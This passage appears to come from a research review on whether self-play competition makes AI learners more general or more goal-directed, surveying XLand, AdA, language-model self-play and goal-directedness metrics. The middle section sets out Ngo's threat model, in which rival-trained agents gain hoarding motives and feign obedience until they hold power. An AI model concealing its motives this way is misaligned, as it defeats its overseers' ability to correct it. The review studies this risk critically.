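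*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained on problems with known answers solved more problems than their base models when given a few attempts at each, but fewer when given many. Chae and colleagues then ran the same test on Absolute Zero, using coding models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The self-play models did better with few attempts. The base models did slightly better with many, but this second difference wasn't statistically significant. Self-play may therefore preserve more of the base model's range than ordinary reinforcement learning does, perhaps because it provides more varied problems. The models' output still became less diverse as training continued.

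Chae and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that Absolute Zero can't exceed its base model. In a simplified picture of training, each update changes the probability of a solution as follows:

new probability = old probability × w / Z

Here w is larger for solutions that earned more reward, and Z keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. If a solution's probability starts at zero, it stays at zero after any number of updates. The model learns only from its own attempts, so training can't reinforce a solution that the model never produces. Inventing new problems doesn't change this. SPICE's documents don't change it by themselves either, because the solver still has to find the right answer before training can reward it.

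The argument is valid, but it rules out very little because language models normally give every possible sequence of words some probability, however small. Chae and colleagues therefore add a version for very unlikely solutions, which limits how much their total probability can grow in one step. But a limit of 1% per step, for example, would still allow the total to grow more than 400 million times over 2,000 steps. A neural network also doesn't store a separate probability for each solution, so practice on one problem can change its answers to others.

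*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers what may be the best reply. A long solution is correct only if every step is, so the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time. The base model could already solve the long problem on rare occasions, but for practical purposes the trained model has gained a new ability. This would also explain why training on gradually harder problems could improve a model more than training on the hardest ones from the start.

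Longer training has produced further gains but hasn't settled the dispute. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), 2,000 extra steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the scoring ignored formatting. But in the same paper, another small model got 29 school mathematics problems right only after training, and its base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that training mostly amplifies ways of reasoning established in its earliest stages. These experiments used ordinary reinforcement learning, but Chae and colleagues regard Absolute Zero as the same process with self-made problems, so both the objection and the replies should apply to it too.

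The loss of variety may be easier to fix. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that a small model produced fewer distinct solutions after reinforcement learning in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the worst case, the number of Python problems out of 128 that it could solve in more than one way fell from 73 to 22. A replay method reversed the loss without reducing accuracy. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) traced the narrowing mainly to the model's choice of first step in an arithmetic puzzle. The model could still carry out the other solutions if it started them, and changes aimed at the first step recovered some of the lost variety without lowering pass@1.

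Even if self-play can go beyond the base model in practice, how far it goes depends on that model. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training can get stuck if the base model rarely chooses the right kind of step. Training then reinforces bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found that distillation from a teacher, unlike reinforcement learning, could add reasoning patterns the base model lacked. A setter that is only another copy of the solver has no such patterns to pass on.

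## Is it competition that broadens skills, or variety of tasks?

Most of the experiments that seem to favour competition gave learners both opponents and more varied practice than the comparison systems had. In Gigaflow, for example, simulated drivers met other learners and also drove vehicles of many sizes that handled differently.

Competition and task variety are hard to separate because an opponent is a source of variety. A sumo wrestler whose rival learns to shove, then to trip and then to dodge has effectively practised three tasks. If competition broadens skills only by supplying variety, other varied tasks would work as well, provided they were as easy to produce. Competition has a distinct benefit only if an opponent that adapts teaches something that varied tasks don't.

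### XLand

DeepMind trained agents alongside other learners on a very wide range of tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulator that generates both the worlds agents play in and the games they play there. A world has floors at different heights, ramps, and movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. Each player has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three seconds.

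XLand builds goals out of simple relations, such as being near, holding or seeing something. For example, a player might meet its goal either by holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one or by seeing the opponent. Each game lasts two minutes, and a player earns a point for every moment its goal is met. Players can't see each other's goals. XLand can generate more than 10^37 different two-player games from these pieces.

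The games range from pure cooperation to pure conflict. Stooke and colleagues list the combinations of conditions in which at least one player scores, and define a game's competitiveness as the share of these in which some player doesn't score.

| First player's goal | Second player's goal | Competitiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Get the yellow pyramid near the yellow sphere | The same | 0 |
| Hold the yellow sphere | Stand near the yellow pyramid | 2/3 |
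| See the opponent | Stay out of the opponent's sight | 1 |

The middle row shows a weakness of this measure. Neither player has any reason to obstruct the other, yet the game counts as fairly competitive because there are more ways for only one player to succeed than for both.

Training had three layers.

1. Each agent learned by reinforcement learning on a changing set of tasks.
2. Before using a task, the software had the agent and a randomly moving player try it ten times each. It rejected tasks that the agent already did well, tasks where the agent did no better than the random player, and tasks where random movement was good enough. Population-based training adjusted the thresholds.
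3. The best agent of each generation taught the next one and joined its pool of possible co-players. The pool started with one player that did nothing and one that moved at random.

The first two of the five generations earned rewards for reaching a goal, then undoing it, then reaching it again, which encouraged them to explore.

The agents attempted 11,746 tasks that had been kept out of training. The last generation scored at least once in 95% of them. The rest were impossible even for people, usually because they required making an unwilling opponent hold something or stand somewhere. Agents also became more reliable. The relative score that they reached or exceeded on 90% of tasks rose from 23% in the second generation to 82% in the fifth.

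The final agent could also play versions of hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag, neither of which was among its training games. In one world without a ramp, it threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab and walked up it. The researchers say this may have been a search for a way up, or just a habit of moving objects around when stuck.

The agent mostly failed in situations that were missing from its training. It walked into chasms and got trapped, because every place in the training worlds had a way out. It couldn't build several ramps in a row, or lead another player to a particular floor even when that player was following it. It learned to lead the other player after 30 minutes of extra training. Across a set of hand-written tasks, the agent scored 39% of a generous upper limit without extra training and 77% with it, while an agent trained from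 scratch for the same 30 minutes scored 9%.

### What XLand can't separate

Stooke and colleagues measured how much parts of their system contributed to scores on the harder tasks. Removing population-based training lowered performance by about 20%, and also replacing the specialised network with a simpler one lowered it by about another 30%. Removing the task filter lowered it by about 65%. No version removed the opponents or trained agents only on solo or cooperative games. The results therefore show that well-chosen tasks were very important, but not whether any of them had to involve a rival.

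From the third generation on, the filter increasingly selected games with stronger co-players and more competitive goals, although it wasn't programmed to favor them. This fits the idea that capable opponents are a good source of difficult but solvable problems. But the filter selected tasks only by how well the agent and the random player performed, so its selections aren't evidence that losing to a rival teaches more than failing at an equally hard solo task.

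The other finding is evidence for variety. The researchers saved 13 versions of the final agent during training and had every pair play hide-and-seek. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking, and the advantage shifted back and forth between the two roles as it would in an arms race, even though these versions had never trained against each other. The researchers think the agent learned the relevant skills from other games, some of which rewarded it for keeping another player in sight. But it had also trained with agents from earlier generations, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from opponents.

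### AdA

DeepMind's next agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), learned mostly without opponents. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained it in a new version of XLand with rules that it might have to discover. For instance, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. AdA gets several attempts at each task and keeps its memory when the world resets between them, so it can experiment first and use what it learns in later attempts.

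The main version of AdA trained alone, on a pool of 25 billion tasks. On over 80% of the test tasks, its scores rose with more attempts. On 30 hand-written tasks, it improved at about the same rate as human players, although they complained of lag. As in the first XLand experiment, the agent failed at something its training rarely required, in this case using one object as a tool to move another.

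AdA also trained on tasks that grew harder as it improved, but without a rival making them harder. The best method generated tasks at random and kept those where the agent seemed to have the most room for improvement. It judged this by estimating regret, the quantity that PAIRED's setter tries to maximise. Agents trained this way did much better than those trained on randomly chosen tasks. Increasing the pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion also raised scores, especially for larger networks. Each of these comparisons used only one training run per version, although the researchers say that results varied little between runs.

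Bauer and colleagues trained another agent on a mixture of solo tasks and two-player tasks in which both players had the same goal. Like the solo agent, it didn't train on competitive games. It adapted on almost 90% of its test tasks, and pairs of copies learned during a task to divide the work, for example by standing on opposite sides of a wall and passing objects over it. Its score can't be compared with the solo agent's 80%, because the second agent had a larger network, fewer training steps and different tests.

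AdA is good evidence that an agent can learn to adapt to a wide range of tasks without competing, at least within one simulator. But a defender of competition can point out that making the network larger helped less when the tasks were simpler. The researchers suggest that multi-agent settings may be particularly important for larger agents, because the complexity of these settings has no fixed limit. The problem problem also applies here, because people had to design XLand's objects and rules.

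### Many environments and no opponents

Today's most general AI systems are language models, which learn first from text written by people and then partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Leading laboratories publish little about their latest methods, so we can't rule out a larger role for self-play. But language models could discuss law, write programs and translate poetry before researchers began training them to play games against opponents.

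The models didn't have to compete to learn from human text, even if that text is itself the product of people competing and cooperating over thousands of years.

Recent work has increased the number of environments used in the reinforcement learning stage. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduced 400, with tasks such as sorting lists, solving Sudoku puzzles and finding integrals. Each environment is a program that generates problems and checks answers. It starts with its easiest problems and adds a harder level whenever the model gets at least 90% right at the hardest level so far. This keeps most problems solvable but not trivial for the model, which is also the main statistical advantage of training against an evenly matched opponent. Models trained at a fixed difficulty either ran out of useful problems or learned inefficiently.

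Zeng and colleagues started with a small model whose original training had stopped producing much improvement. Training in the 400 environments raised its average on six reasoning tests by 3.37 points, while continuing the original training with more than three times the computation raised it by 0.49. A fairer comparison started from a different model and used the same set-up for both kinds of training. In that comparison, training in the 400 environments beat training on 103,000 mathematics problems by about two points. But experts had to build the environments by hand, which is the kind of labour that self-play should save.

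Other researchers have automated that work and found similar benefits for agents that use software tools. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from none to almost 2,000, and the average score on four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Gains slowed after about 500 environments, and a web search test accounted for about half the total gain. In *Agent World Model* (2026), training on ten generated environments made the model much worse, while 100 improved it substantially and 526 improved it further. *SPADE* (2026) cites similar results from Endless Terminals, a set of 3,255 command-line tasks on which training with a standard algorithm and pass-or-fail rewards was enough to produce gains. None of these experiments compared variety with competition, so they show that variety can help without competition but not that it works better.

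*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) offers a reason why opponents might be a poor substitute for new environments. Write V(E) for how well an agent does in environment E. Adding tasks inside one environment, E₀, improves

V(E₀)

while adding environments improves

the average of V(E) over many different E

Getting better at beating opponents needn't make a system better at a wider variety of tasks, or vice versa. An opponent at Go can keep finding new strategies for years, but the board and the rules never change. By this reasoning, self-play at a single game adds variety in strategies, which is less useful for broadening skills than variety in tasks. Li and colleagues found a benefit from using 23 families of games rather than 4, which fits this explanation.

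Narrow training can make a model less general even without an opponent. In preliminary experiments for *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning kept improving in their training environments while getting worse in unfamiliar ones.

### Learning mathematics from Snake

Simple games can improve a model's mathematics without a learning opponent, so the gains from SPIRAL's games don't by themselves show that competition is what makes games useful. *Play to Generalize* (2025), by Xie, Ma and colleagues, used a method called ViGaL to train a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on two games. In Rotation, the model receives two pictures of an object and identifies whether it has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. In Snake, it receives a board with two snakes and picks the best and worst next moves. Neither snake was controlled by an opponent that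 learned from the model's play, because another program had generated the positions in advance and fixed rules determined the reward.

| Training | Average on three visual mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 47.7% |
| Snake | 49.4% |
| Rotation | 49.3% |
| Both games | 50.6% |
| Mathematics problems (MM-Eureka) | 50.1% |

The model trained on both games scored half a point higher than MM-Eureka, which other researchers had trained from the same starting model on mathematics. That difference is too small to mean much, particularly as the training data and amounts of practice weren't matched. Xie and colleagues also report that the game-trained model led by 28.7 points in geometry, but most of that lead comes from one test on which MM-Eureka scored 3.8% and the starting model scored 45.6%. A drop that large probably has more to do with how MM-Eureka gave its answers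 than with its knowledge of geometry.

ViGaL tested whether the content of the game mattered by giving random labels to the Snake moves, a check that would have been useful for SPIRAL. With random labels, the average across mathematics, geometry and questions about scenes of blocks was 49.4%, almost the same as the untrained model's 49.1%. Correct labels raised it to 62.3%, so the content did matter, although the questions about blocks accounted for most of the gain. The game prompts also contained some mathematical advice, such as how to calculate the distance to the nearest apple, and removing it reduced the gain in mathematics from 1.7 points to 0.3.

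### Models that reward each other

Other learners can also help a model without competing against it. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, trained pairs of language models on mathematics problems without giving them the answers. Each model answers a question 12 times. It receives a reward of 1 for each answer that matches its partner's most common answer and 0 otherwise, so neither model gains when the other fails.

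A model can also learn from its own most common answer, but this reinforces its mistakes. Yang and colleagues analyse a simplified case with one right answer and all wrong answers treated as one. In this case, a model becomes certain of whichever answer it initially gives more than 50% of the time. When two models teach each other, both end up right if their initial chances of being right add up to more than 100%, and wrong if they add up to less.

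| Chances of being right at the start | Each learns from itself | Each learns from the other |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 20% | One right, one wrong | Both right |
| 60% and 30% | One right, one wrong | Both wrong |

The second row follows from the same theorem, though the paper emphasises cases like the first. A partner can make a model better or worse, so the method depends on the two models being good at different things.

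Four models' average scores across seven tests of mathematics, programming and science rose by 3.0 to 7.9 points. Because this method trains two models, Yang and colleagues also compared it with training the same two separately on their own majority answers, using the same total computation and the same number of answers at test time. Pairs that had taught each other scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher than pairs trained separately when they combined their answers.

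Differences between the partners seem to explain much of the benefit. By the end of training, two models from the same family agreed on 80% of questions, while two from different families agreed on 68%. Giving one of them reworded questions lowered agreement to 60%. Across 12 training runs, pairs that agreed less improved more.

The method even outscored training on the correct answers, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. This lead deserves some caution because, for Qwen2.5-7B, all of it came from a multiple-choice science test on which the untrained model scored about as well as guessing. Training on correct answers produced better scores on five of the other six tests. But the budget-matched result still shows that training with another learner can help without competition.

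### The closest comparisons so far

The table lists the experiments that came closest to changing one thing at a time. Some compare learning opponents with fixed opponents or none, and others compare different sources of tasks or rewards.

| Experiment | What differed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's driving models | Whether some of the other cars learned too | Simulator and objective | Practically a tie: 93.11 at best with other learners, 93.01 without |
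| Capture the Flag agents playing "fetch" | Whether training had opponents | Type of agent | No opponents won, by 44 flags to 37 |
| He and colleagues, unfamiliar social games | Self-play or a fixed opponent | Starting model; each learner controlled a whole team | Fixed opponent won, by about 47% to 42.8% |
| Wei and colleagues, software repair | Self-made bugs or human-written problems | Starting model, projects, settings and steps | Self-made bugs won throughout training |
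| Wei and colleagues, bug setter's reward | Whether the setter's reward depended on the solver | The rest of the system | Nearly a tie |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | Imitating play in 29 game families or solutions to other problems | Teacher and amount of text | Games won, by 62.5% to 60.8% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 400 environments or one mathematics collection | Starting model and set-up | Environments won by about 2 points |
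| Yang and colleagues | Rewards from a partner or from oneself | Models and computation | Partner won by 2.0 to 3.1 points |

The first three rows compare training with and without opponents that learn, and learning opponents brought no clear advantage in any of them. All three tests may have favoured training without them, because the fetch agents had practised the test itself, the social games used the same fixed opponent in training and testing, and the driving test used traffic that didn't learn. Self-play won clearly in software repair, but it did almost as well when the setter had no incentive to defeat the solver. The remaining results favour varied material or an independent source of feedback, but only by a few points. The evidence therefore leans towards variety, but nobody has properly tested competition against equally varied solo practice on a broad set of unfamiliar tasks.

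### The missing experiment

XLand would be a good place to run that test, because the same worlds and objects can support solo, cooperative and competitive games. Researchers could train four groups of agents:

- **Solo:** each agent plays alone, and the software chooses tasks that it completes about as often as the competitive agents win.
- **Cooperative:** agents learn together and share every reward.
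- **Competitive:** agents learn together, and one side's gain is the other's loss.
- **Borrowed opponents:** agents compete against frozen players saved from a separate competitive run, in the order in which they appeared there.

The last group would face opponents that were just as varied and improved on the same schedule, but never adapted to the agent they were training. If the competitive group became more general than this one, the difference would have to come from its opponents adapting to the agent. If the two groups became equally general, and more so than the solo group, opponents would be useful mainly as a source of varied and increasingly difficult practice.

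Every group should start from the same network and use the same algorithm and the same total computation, including the computation used to train opponents. The researchers should repeat the experiment with a few worlds and with many, because opponents may help most when there is little other variety. They would also need to run each version several times and test the agents in simulators that none of the groups had used. A version for language models could use software projects and long research tasks instead.

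Finally, they should record how much human work each version required, since competition might save labour even if it produced no better agents.

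## Does competition make learners more goal-directed?

Training against rivals could make a system more agentic even if it doesn't make it more general. Richard Ngo gives reasons to expect this in two essays, *Multi-agent safety* (2020) and *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021). In the later essay, he suggests that competition among humans drove much of our deception, manipulation and desire for power. If so, an AGI trained to answer questions or do other limited tasks might be safer and less goal-directed than one trained among rivals.

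### From gathering food to feigning obedience

Ngo gives the example of agents in a virtual world that earn rewards only for gathering food. When they compete for that food, an agent may gather more by working out the physics of the simulation, inventing a way to communicate or forming a coalition. The pressure to learn these things comes from the other agents rather than from the reward function. Ngo predicts that the most intelligent behaviour of such systems will arise this way, because researchers will find it much easier to reward food than to recognise and reward abstract thought.

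This weakens the usual way of controlling a system, which is to reward good behaviour and penalise bad. Ngo points out that in a virtual contest for food, it may not be clear what counts as bad behaviour, since the tasks needn't correspond to anything people want done.

Ngo expects habits such as gathering resources and building coalitions to help in almost every situation that the training produces. Very long training would reinforce these habits until the agent pursued resources for their own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that agents with very different goals all have reasons to seek things like resources, but his argument starts with an agent that already has goals, while Ngo's is about how training gives it goals.

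Suppose developers then fine-tune the agent to run a company and don't want it to hoard resources for itself. The agent could lose the motive to hoard, or it could keep the motive and realise that the best way to amass resources is to feign obedience until it has more power. Either way, it would look like a good chief executive. Ngo thinks concealment is more likely, because it takes only one extra inference, whereas losing the motive means undoing what a very long period of training reinforced. He compares this to human drives, which evolution shaped over a very long time and which a few years of learning a job do not remove.

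### Ngo's doubts and his readers' objections

Ngo's *Multi-agent safety* opens with the caveat that when a single agent trains in a complex environment, challenges from the environment could play the same role as challenges from other agents. If so, the danger comes from long, open-ended training, and rivals are just one way of providing it. In the 2021 essay, he says he doesn't believe all eight of its claims as stated. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), he told Filan that most of the problem lies in the single system. He said that having many agents makes the problem harder, but that he would solve the single-agent case first.

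Ngo's proposed remedy is to include human instructions in the virtual world, reward agents heavily for obeying them, and make the instructions often conflict with what the agents already want. A commenter replied that the problem with training a chief executive would recur. Agents that already wanted to survive and gather resources could learn that obedience helps with both, without coming to value obedience itself. Ngo answered that it might matter a lot whether the new task starts 20% or 99% of the way through training. He added that instructions can target the unwanted motives directly, which is much harder when training an agent to run a company. He agreed that the concern remained.

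Another commenter was more pessimistic. If software rewards jumping by measuring how long agents stay off the ground, they will learn to leap from cliffs. If agents obey a voice from the sky, one of them can climb a tree and shout "bring food". The others would then have a reason to distrust any instruction that didn't exactly match the format of human instructions.

Readers of the 2021 essay questioned whether competition leads to deception in particular. One pointed out that honesty also arose in humans through multi-agent evolution. Another replied that it arose because groups benefited from ways to make commitments or discourage lying, and that a lone system trained by humans faces no such pressure. A population of learners might face it, but they could then become honest only with each other. Both readers were extrapolating from a single species, so experiments on what competing agents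 learn about deception are a better guide than this exchange.

### Tactics, motives and the limits of the game

The evidence fits the first part of Ngo's argument well. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned to build forts and lock ramps away, although neither was directly rewarded. Locking the ramps away is close to what Ngo had in mind, because it denies a rival a resource. But solo training also produces behaviour that isn't directly rewarded. DeepMind's AdA trained without an opponent and was rewarded for reaching goals, and it learned to experiment first and use the results in later attempts.

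How useful resources and coalitions are depends on the contest. In a two-player zero-sum game, neither side can gain by helping the other, so coalitions are useless in chess, Go or one-on-one sumo. They become useful when there are three or more players or when interests partly overlap, but most of the famous self-play systems trained under neither condition. Resources are useful in more kinds of contest, including StarCraft. But they are also useful to an agent on its own, so a rival mainly adds a reason to have more than someone else.

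Competition produced a lot of planning in AlphaZero and KataGo but no sign of goals outside the game, since these programs can't represent anything beyond the board. This counts against the broad claim that competition by itself makes learners pursue wider goals. It hardly weakens Ngo's version of the claim, which is about simulated worlds rich enough for agents to develop theories and form alliances. Ngo himself cited the Go and StarCraft agents as evidence that becoming strong at hard tasks doesn't give an agent very general cognitive skills.

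There is much less evidence that useful habits become lasting motives. After hundreds of millions of games, the hide-and-seek agents were no better than beginners at enclosing a cylinder with boxes. Agents trained by plain self-play in the AlphaStar experiments often forgot how to beat earlier versions of themselves. Ngo's claim covers only habits that help throughout training, so the loss of particular tactics doesn't refute it. But an autocurriculum keeps changing what works, which may leave too few such habits to support the claim. XLand's agents also had a different goal from game to game, so no object was always worth hoarding. Their training reinforced, throughout, the pursuit of whatever goal the software gave them.

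The argument about concealment also depends on the agent having a motive that extends beyond the episode in which it earns its reward, because otherwise it would gain nothing by waiting. The agent must understand, too, that developers are judging its behaviour and that behaving well now will bring it power later. If it already meets these conditions, it may indeed need only one more inference to conceal its motive. Otherwise it needs several, and losing the motive could be the simpler change.

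Language models also complicate the argument. In 2020 Ngo thought GPT-3 came closest to his picture of long pretraining followed by a little fine-tuning, although he wasn't sure it was useful to describe the model as having motivations. But GPT-3's pretraining consisted of predicting text, without opponents. When researchers add self-play to a model like this, as in SPIRAL, the competition comes late and is brief. If early training is as hard to override as Ngo believes, a short period of competition at the end shouldn't change a model's core motives much. This conclusion would be weaker if competition made up a much larger share of training.

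### Long tasks without opponents

If competition were necessary for agency, models trained without it should be poor at tasks that take many steps. The usual measure is the time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of GPT-5, which was added to the chart in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The November update,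 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore included tasks that take people far longer.

METR also explains why a long task differs from many short ones. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times. A typical task of several hours might be debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. To succeed at such work, a model must keep pursuing the same outcome as circumstances change.

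These gains don't seem to have needed opponents. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, reinforcement learning drove progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Some of the newest models may have trained partly against other learners, but competition is a much less plausible explanation for all of the gains.

The exact horizons are uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis,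 but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Everyday work also seems to be harder than the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success and calculated that estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times what OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times what Google measured. Judgement is a particular weakness. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Training against rivals might conceivably help, since negotiation and strategy involve judgement, but so might many other kinds of practice.

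The idea that long tasks require competitive training still fails after these corrections, since even an hour of skilled work involves many connected steps. Time horizons are weaker evidence about Ngo's worry, because they measure how well a model pursues a goal that somebody gave it, while Ngo is concerned with goals that the model itself brings to the task. They also combine ability with effort, so a model that fails a ten-hour task because it can't do the work would have the same horizon as one that fails because it stops trying.

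### Measuring a mouse's interest in cheese

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure goal-directedness more directly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is reasonable to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is based on how much attributing goals improves those predictions.

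1. Choose a goal that the system might have.
2. For every level of success at that goal, work out the most random behaviour that would achieve it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and choosing the most random behaviour avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does.
3. Find the level that best predicts the system's actual choices, and compare those predictions with guessing.

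For a single decision, the score is

MEG = average of (ln p − ln u)

where p is the probability that the best prediction gave to the action the system took, and u is the probability of that action under random choice. With several decisions, the scores add up.

Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at either the left or the right end. It sees where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to moving towards the cheese and 0.2 to moving away. The average of ln p is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse's score is 0.19. The same calculation gives the other values in the table.

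| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | MEG with respect to cheese |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

In the last row, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score as one that always reaches it, because its behavior is just as predictable from the cheese's position. MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign for worse-than-random performance would separate the two.

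The highest possible score grows with the number of decisions, and is 6.9 for ten two-way choices. Comparing the scores of a self-play agent in a long game and a solo agent in a short maze would therefore be misleading. A fair test would put both in the same environment. The score also depends on how demanding the goal is. In a small grid world, an optimal agent's score with respect to the true reward fell as the target grew from one square to four, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

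One of the paper's theorems is directly relevant to Ngo's argument. If an agent's choices can affect a final outcome only through some intermediate quantity, the agent appears at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate quantity as towards the outcome. In a contest that agents can win only by collecting food, for example, an agent that cares only about winning will look at least as interested in food as in victory. Researchers therefore can't tell from its behaviour in the contest whether training has given it a motive to hoard. They would have to move it to a world where food no longer helps and see whether it keeps collecting.

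MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG has limits. A low score may mean only that the researchers tested the wrong goal, which is a serious problem if the worry is a motive that nobody thought of. Any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score when the possible goals concern only its own actions, so applying MEG to a language model's text would reveal little. Calculating the score also requires running many policies in the environment, which may be impractical outside small environments.

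Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that is easier to compute, based on whether a policy looks nearly optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few situations. They too tested their measure in toy environments.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because it finds conceptual and technical problems both in the MEG definition and in attempts to find goals inside a model. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. The objection is strongest against absolute scores, which depend on what the observer chooses to look at. A comparison between two learners is less vulnerable because the observer can make the same choices for both.

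### Do language models use what they have?

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* applies a more practical measure to commercial models. It compares what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and each measurement of a block is off by a random amount, typically about 10%. The model can measure the blocks any number of times. A separate task tests only how accurately it can estimate a block's height.

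For instance, two randomly chosen blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17 centimetres, but its towers average only 16.2. It has gained 1.2 of the 2 centimetres it could have gained over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.6. A less skilled model that could average only 16.2 would score 1 for the same towers, because the score measures how fully a model uses its skill, not how much skill it has.

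Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took the tests in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, but every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the others when it also had to plan the arrangement. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

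The models ranked in roughly the same order on each of the four main tasks, and mostly also in a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests a fairly stable property of each model, at least in block stacking. The tests measure only how hard a model works towards the goal in its prompt. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, a model might take few measurements because its training also taught it to finish quickly. The researchers had trouble testing the reasoning models of the time, which often invented the environment's replies, and far stronger models have since appeared, so the scores are out of date.

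In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the agent coped well when the researchers changed the environment without making the task harder, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first. But irrelevant cues that resembled a goal could distract it. The researchers also tested whether they could read information about the goal from the model's internal activity, before and after it reasoned. Internal evidence would be especially useful for testing Ngo's hypothesis, because an agent that was feigning obedience would pass a behavioural test.

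### A direct test

These evaluations of grid-world policies and commercial models don't compare training with opponents to training without them. The main self-play experiments on language models don't show whether competition makes learners more goal-directed either, because SPIRAL, Absolute Zero and R-Zero reported scores on reasoning and knowledge tests, not measures of goal-directedness.

The model in *MARSHAL* attended more to other speakers after training on games, but solo practice might have had the same effect. Wei and colleagues' software agents got better at longer tasks through self-play, but they improved almost as much when the bug setter had no incentive to make the solver fail. Neither result shows that competition makes a model try harder or plan further ahead.

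The block-stacking tests could provide a first answer with fairly few resources. Researchers could train some copies of a model by self-play, others against frozen opponents, and others on solo problems of similar difficulty, using the same amount of computation for each. Because the tests measure ability separately, a copy that had only become better at measuring or planning wouldn't count as more goal-directed. Researchers could also have the same copies play unfamiliar games, and record how many moves ahead each one planned and how accurately it predicted its opponent.

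Testing Ngo's hypothesis would require a richer world, with food or tools to collect and at least three agents so that coalitions can form. One group of agents would train there with rivals, and another would train there alone on tasks that reward collecting equally often. Researchers would then briefly fine-tune both groups to stop hoarding and move them, without further training, to a world where hoarding is neither rewarded nor penalised. If only the competitive group resumed hoarding, that would be good evidence that rivalry produces motives which fine-tuning only hides. If both groups resumed hoarding, the long training would be the more likely cause, as Ngo allows in the opening caveat.

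## Does competition teach deception, or honesty and cooperation?

Ngo's argument about motives assumes that rivalry drove much of human deception. But rivals also form alliances and build reputations, so game theory predicts deception in some contests and honesty in others. The training experiments fit this prediction. Whether learners became more deceptive depended mainly on what earned the reward, who judged the result and whether one side could gain only at the other's expense, and less on whether other learners were present.

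### Why bluffing pays

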